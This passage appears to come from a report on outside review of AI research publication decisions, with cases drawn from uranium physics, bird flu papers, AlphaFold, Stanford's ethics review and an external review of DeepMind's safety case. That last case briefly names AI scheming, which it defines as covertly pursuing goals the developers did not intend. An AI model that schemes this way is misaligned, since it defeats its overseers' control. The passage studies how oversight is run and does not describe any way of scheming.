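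One result is very little evidence of a reviewer's accuracy, though. Wintle and colleagues gave each person 25 questions because earlier work had shown that accuracy scores are unstable with fewer than 20. A group that sends out two results a year and asks one yes-or-no question about each would need ten years to score one reviewer. With five questions per result, it would need two years, although answers about the same paper tend to be right or wrong together. Several groups could also pool their logs.

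Withheld results are much harder to score. If the group keeps the diagnostic secret and nothing happens, the secrecy may have prevented 40 days of acceleration or none. If no other team publishes it, they may have failed to find it, kept it quiet, or thought it too minor to write up. The group learns something only when another team releases the same result, which shows how long rediscovery took and what developers do with it. Reviewers are therefore more likely to hear about a release that went wrong than about a result that was withheld needlessly, which could make them too cautious over time. Setting a date to reconsider each withheld result would partly help.

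### Signs that a review is failing

The easiest sign to spot that a review isn't working is that it never changes a decision. A group should expect reviewers to say "publish" often but not every time, because it should send out only results it has some reason to worry about. If a working review would change one decision in five, counting redactions and delays, there is an 11% chance that ten papers in a row go through unchanged and a 1% chance that twenty do. After twenty, either the group is sending out the wrong papers or it is ignoring the answers. The group should be just as suspicious of a panel that blocks every paper.

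The group can also use the log to check whether it always asks the same friends. If it can't name a reviewer who has ever given it an unwelcome answer, it should let someone else pick the next panel.

Even with good reviewers, a review can be worthless if it comes too late. If reviewers receive the file after the team has announced the paper, given a talk or promised a funder a publication date, their answers can affect little beyond the wording. Comparing the date of each file with the first public mention of the result can reveal a late review. This takes a few minutes, and the finding is hard to dispute.

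Finally, the queue may grow. If two results arrive each month and the panel finishes one, twelve will be waiting after a year, and the newest will wait another year. Teams facing that wait start to describe their results as too minor to need review. The group should then recruit more reviewers or send out fewer results. Asking the same three people to read faster would keep the queue short, but they would probably skip the discussion, where someone would have noticed that A and B had never questioned the 5%.

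## What outside review has done where it was tried

Nobody has published a test of the whole procedure, but people have tried parts of it. The five cases below come from physics, biology and AI, and differ in how closely they resemble a decision about whether publishing a result would speed up AI capabilities.

| Case | Who reviewed | What they saw | What changed | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
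| Uranium papers, 1940 | Physicists, several of whom worked on uranium | Full papers | Journals held back sensitive papers | Authors waited until after the war for credit |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | A US government advisory board | Full papers, then revised papers and new data | The board first advised redaction, then publication | Hundreds of hours, and more than six months' delay |
| AlphaFold's protein structures, 2020–21 | Over 30 experts consulted by DeepMind | Not stated | DeepMind released predictions it had considered leaving out | Not stated |
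| Stanford AI grant proposals | A panel of Stanford faculty | The proposal and a statement of its risks | 58% of researchers surveyed said it influenced their project's design | A written statement, and revisions for some teams |
| DeepMind's safety case, 2026 | Six outside researchers | Public documents | No reported change at DeepMind | About four person-months |

### The uranium papers of 1940

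In early 1939 physicists learned that neutrons can split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons to cause another, the chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to persuade laboratories outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that physicists at Columbia University asked their journal to hold their papers, and that colleagues in Washington and Britain agreed to cooperate.

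Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold its results. It doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees, and it feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first. In April the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5), which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because one group's decision to publish was enough to undo everyone else's restraint.

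A second attempt, confined to the United States, succeeded a year later. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, got the National Research Council to set up a committee to screen papers before publication. Journal editors sent doubtful papers on uranium to Breit, who usually mailed them to the five other members of his subcommittee and told the editors the outcome. The members let some papers through as harmless and restricted the others to a small number of researchers. The US government's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), calls the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication" and stresses that it was voluntary. Smyth had worked on the project, so his assessment is not independent, and he gave no count of the papers.

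Physicists were already withholding two of the most valuable results before the committee began work. At Columbia, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it good for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi thought secrecy absurd, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, asked him to keep the measurement private. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. This is the best evidence in the five cases that withholding a result slowed someone down.

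The other result was a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton, who predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also be split. That element was plutonium, and Turner didn't realise he had described the easiest route to a bomb. He sent the paper to Szilard, who persuaded him to delay publication. A few weeks later two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process, because they hadn't connected their work with fission. Authors can't send a dangerous result to reviewers if they don't recognise the danger, which is another reason to let someone else choose what goes to review.

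Physicists who kept their results secret mainly lost credit for them. Breit expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates. Szilard had also proposed extra pay for young physicists who held back their work, but the government committee he approached did almost nothing. Even after the war, John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, consulted a former head of the bomb project's declassification committee about papers he was about to print, although he thought they revealed nothing beyond what the official history had already indicated (APS News, 2024).

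Little of this carries over directly to AI. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, but AI researchers can post a preprint without asking an editor. The physicists also wanted to keep results from Germany while the United States used them, whereas a group worried about capability acceleration has to worry about its own side's use too. Several reviewers worked on uranium themselves, and Pegram sat on the subcommittee that could judge his own university's papers, so they were not fully outside reviewers. The case does show that scientists can organise a review by mail within weeks when they agree about the danger, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would handle a result whose danger they disputed.

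### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the standing board described earlier, had to judge two papers whose danger was disputed. Both reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. The natural virus rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. The NIH, which manages the board, had funded both teams.

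Eight members received the full papers on 12 October 2011, and the rest of the board soon joined them. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* (2012), they spent five and a half weeks on the question, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls. They recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The members wrote in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (Berns, Casadevall and colleagues, 2012) that they were unanimous.

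Arturo Casadevall, a board member, initially disliked redaction but came to think the experiments were too easy to repeat. Paul Keim, the board's chair, didn't expect the details to stay secret forever. He told CIDRAP News, in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), that he hoped to give work on vaccines and drugs a head start. He also said nobody knew exactly how dangerous the results were.

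Four months later, at a meeting on 29 and 30 March 2012, the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

New information accounts for part of the reversal. The researchers had presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February and explained that the altered viruses didn't necessarily kill the ferrets, which some people had not understood. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) also mentions new evidence from the field that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains.

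But the board's options had also changed. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told members that export controls and freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to quickly set up a system for sharing the details selectively. Redaction would therefore have kept the details from the health officials who needed them, so the board had to choose between full publication and none. Keim and several other members said afterwards that they would have preferred controlled access. The vote therefore doesn't show how many members preferred full publication to redaction.

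The new information didn't settle the main factual dispute either. The majority thought the virus described in Fouchier's revised paper was not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals, while the minority thought it was. The minority also doubted the findings would help much in the near future, because the surveillance systems of the time couldn't detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Keim said even members who had voted to publish were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was.

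Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, criticised the process in a letter that soon leaked. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes his complaints. He thought NIH officials had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication. He said the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research, and so had an interest in the outcome. He also said the board had heard from nobody involved in frontline control of the disease, and he called the classified security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard.

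The NIH rejected most of this. The official responsible for the board replied in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) that Osterholm had received the draft agenda a week before the meeting and sent no comments. She also said surveillance experts had attended and many members had found the briefing thorough. Osterholm's employer publishes CIDRAP News, and the official was defending her own meeting, so neither account is neutral. However, members had two hours to read the revised papers, and another dissenter, David Relman, separately complained that he had too little time to assess new data that no peer reviewer had checked.

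The board's independence was also in doubt because the NIH had funded the research, ran the board and paid for the work of many scientists on it. Michael Imperiale, a member who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that he had considered the risk of offending a funder, but said he had followed his conscience. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, proposed replacing the board with a commission that had its own staff and budget, and limiting the role of any agency that had funded the research under review. A retired judge, she had served on the board and voted against publishing Fouchier's full paper.

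Ehrlich estimated that the review took hundreds of hours, and Kawaoka's paper came out more than six months after the first members received it. Outsiders criticised the board on the basis of rumours and inaccurate leaks, which members couldn't correct without breaking their promise of confidentiality. In the wider controversy, 40 flu researchers began a pause in such experiments that lasted a year, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*.

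Board members had to imagine a few malicious people copying a recipe, while a reviewer of the 5% diagnostic has to imagine ordinary companies adopting a useful method. The board's judgments of danger are therefore little evidence of how well anyone can estimate capability acceleration. Its trouble with redaction is much more relevant. Before a group offers its reviewers the option "share it only with safety researchers", it should work out who would receive the result, under what agreement, and who would run the arrangement, because otherwise reviewers may agree on an option that isn't available.

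### AlphaFold's protein structures

DeepMind's consultation over AlphaFold is closer to an AI publication decision. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists use to understand diseases and design drugs. In 2020, as it became clear how well the system worked, the company considered whether releasing it could help someone cause harm. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights, because its own staff lacked expertise in many of these fields.

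The experts concluded that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, since many practical barriers would remain. Many of them argued for free and widespread access. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to include them with clear labels, so that biologists would know which parts of a structure to trust. An internal committee then endorsed the plan. In 2021 DeepMind published the method and code, along with a database of more than 350,000 structures, according to EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures*. It expanded the database to over 200 million structures the following year.

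This is good evidence that outsiders can improve a release and can push for openness as well as caution. It is weaker evidence about the risk assessment, because DeepMind sought out the experts, made the final decision and wrote the account. The account leaves out what the experts read, whether any disagreed and how long the process took.

DeepMind's representatives disagreed about one effect of the consultation. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, said the company had made adjustments to be careful with the structures of viral proteins. According to TIME's *Google's AI Lab, DeepMind, Offers 'Gift to Humanity' with Protein Structure Solution* (2022), a spokesperson later clarified that DeepMind had left these proteins out for technical reasons. If the spokesperson was right, Hassabis had described a technical limitation as a safety measure, and a dated log of reasons would have prevented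 the confusion.

The published accounts also concentrate on misuse of AlphaFold itself and don't describe any estimate of how much its methods would speed up other AI systems. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the breakthrough did support progress in AI models that design new proteins, a field that worries biosecurity experts more than structure prediction does. DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts by then, and again concluded that release was safe. Reviewers who are asked only whether a system could do harm may never consider what other people will build with its methods, so the review file needs a separate question about this.

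### Stanford's review of grant proposals

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review examines AI research before it begins. Researchers must describe how their proposed project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of faculty from several disciplines reads this statement along with the proposal, and the researchers can't receive their grant until they complete the process. *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), by Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, describes the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals to a large AI grant programme, commented on them and sent some back for changes.

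In a follow-up survey, all the researchers who responded were willing to submit future projects to the panel, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The researchers were also giving their own impressions, and may have been generous about the requirements of a programme that had just funded them. "Influenced" can mean anything from a new paragraph to a different experiment. Still, it is encouraging that a compulsory review didn't put them off.

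The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the involvement of people the research would affect, dual use, and unrepresentative data. Few of these questions require predicting how quickly a method will spread through the industry. The reviewers also judged plans, so they couldn't assess unexpected findings such as the diagnostic. They were outside the research teams but came from the same university as the applicants. A safety group can copy the rule that made researchers take part. A funder could hold back a grant until the team has written its case against release and named the findings that would trigger another review.

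### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In the most recent example, six outside researchers reviewed a safety case that DeepMind had published. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and in this one DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), the reviewers' report, is useful here mainly for its discussion of how to run a review.

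Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the reviewers relied on public documents. These didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold. The documents also left it unclear which tools the model could use, which Google staff would have access to it, and whether the argument had influenced the decision to deploy it. The reviewers spent much of their effort filling such gaps. With closer contact, they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing information.

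A group can avoid this waste by letting reviewers ask questions in the first day or two, before they estimate anything. If a reviewer of the diagnostic needs to know whether the 5% saving was measured against a well-tuned training run, one email could save hours of guesswork. When the group can't share something, it should follow Barrett and colleagues' advice to developers: state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access.

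The reviewers began by reading the safety case separately and writing down their doubts. Their combined list contained many of the problems they later worked out in detail, and the members with more experience of AI and safety engineering had spotted more of them. Two members then each checked the logic of one branch of the argument and criticised each other's work. At the end, the team reread the first list, which any panel could do in ten minutes, and found a few significant points that nobody had pursued. The team also tried a formal method for weighing evidence, which made the two people who used it think harder but produced no directly useful results.

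The independent reviewers came from a university and two AI governance organisations. They took the unusual approach of setting out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's wish to confirm its own argument. That approach suits a safety case, where the developer has already argued that the system is safe. On a publication panel, it would bias the answer towards secrecy unless someone argued equally hard for release.

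A single round of the review took four person-months, far more than the day per reviewer suggested earlier for a research result. A safety case covers a whole system and how people use it, so a review file about one method should take much less time. Still, the comparison suggests that a panel shouldn't be expected to reconstruct missing facts within a two-week deadline. The report describes no change that DeepMind made in response. The reviewers had no formal part in any decision, and the argument they examined had already been public for months.

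### How much timing and access mattered

These cases give some support to the advice to review early. Stanford's researchers could still change their plans, and more than half of those surveyed said the review had influenced them. The biosecurity board received finished papers, and Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference in Malta the month before. Board members on both sides of the publication question thought it had reached them too late. In 2007 the board had recommended earlier checks, but the government largely ignored the advice and didn't issue a policy requiring them until March 2012, while the board was meeting.

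Late review can still determine whether a result comes out if someone with control over publication follows the reviewers' advice. Breit's committee read finished papers and kept them out of print because the editors cooperated. But a late review can't easily change the experiment. Nobody has compared early and late review of similar projects, so we can't say how large the difference is.

The bird flu case only partly supports the idea that reviewers who lack details will change their minds once they get them. The board had the full papers from the start but lacked some unpublished data and a clear account of what had happened to the ferrets. That information probably moved some members toward supporting publication, but so did the collapse of the redaction plan, and six members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. The DeepMind review can't confirm the pattern because its reviewers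 never got the missing details.

An early recommendation can depend on a fact that the authors could have supplied. Each reviewer should therefore name the one fact most likely to change their estimate, and the coordinator should try to get these facts before the group decides. They should do this even when all the reviewers agree, since the bird flu board's first recommendation was unanimous.

### Forecasts that nobody checked

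Nobody measured the accuracy of the reviewers' forecasts in any of the five cases. The biosecurity board published its votes and reasons but no probabilities, though some of its predictions were specific enough to check. For example, someone could have asked surveillance laboratories a few years later whether they had used the published mutations, as the majority expected, or had been distracted by them, as the minority feared. DeepMind said in 2022 that it knew of no misuse of AlphaFold, which fits the experts' forecast. But deliberate biological attacks are so rare that a year without one would be likely even if the experts had been wrong.

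The carbon measurement comes closest to a test, because historians can see what happened when others looked for the same result. German scientists tried the same measurement and got it wrong, so the secret lasted longer than anyone could have counted on. But nobody had written down an estimate of how long rediscovery would take, so even in this case we can't tell whether the physicists judged well or were lucky.

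There also appears to be no documented AI case in which outside reviewers changed a decision because publication would speed up capabilities. The experts DeepMind consulted about AlphaFold changed what it released, but for the benefit of biologists. Conjecture's rule would have produced such cases if its panel had ever met and voted. Some cases may be private, since a group that withholds a result on outside advice has good reason not to draw attention to it.
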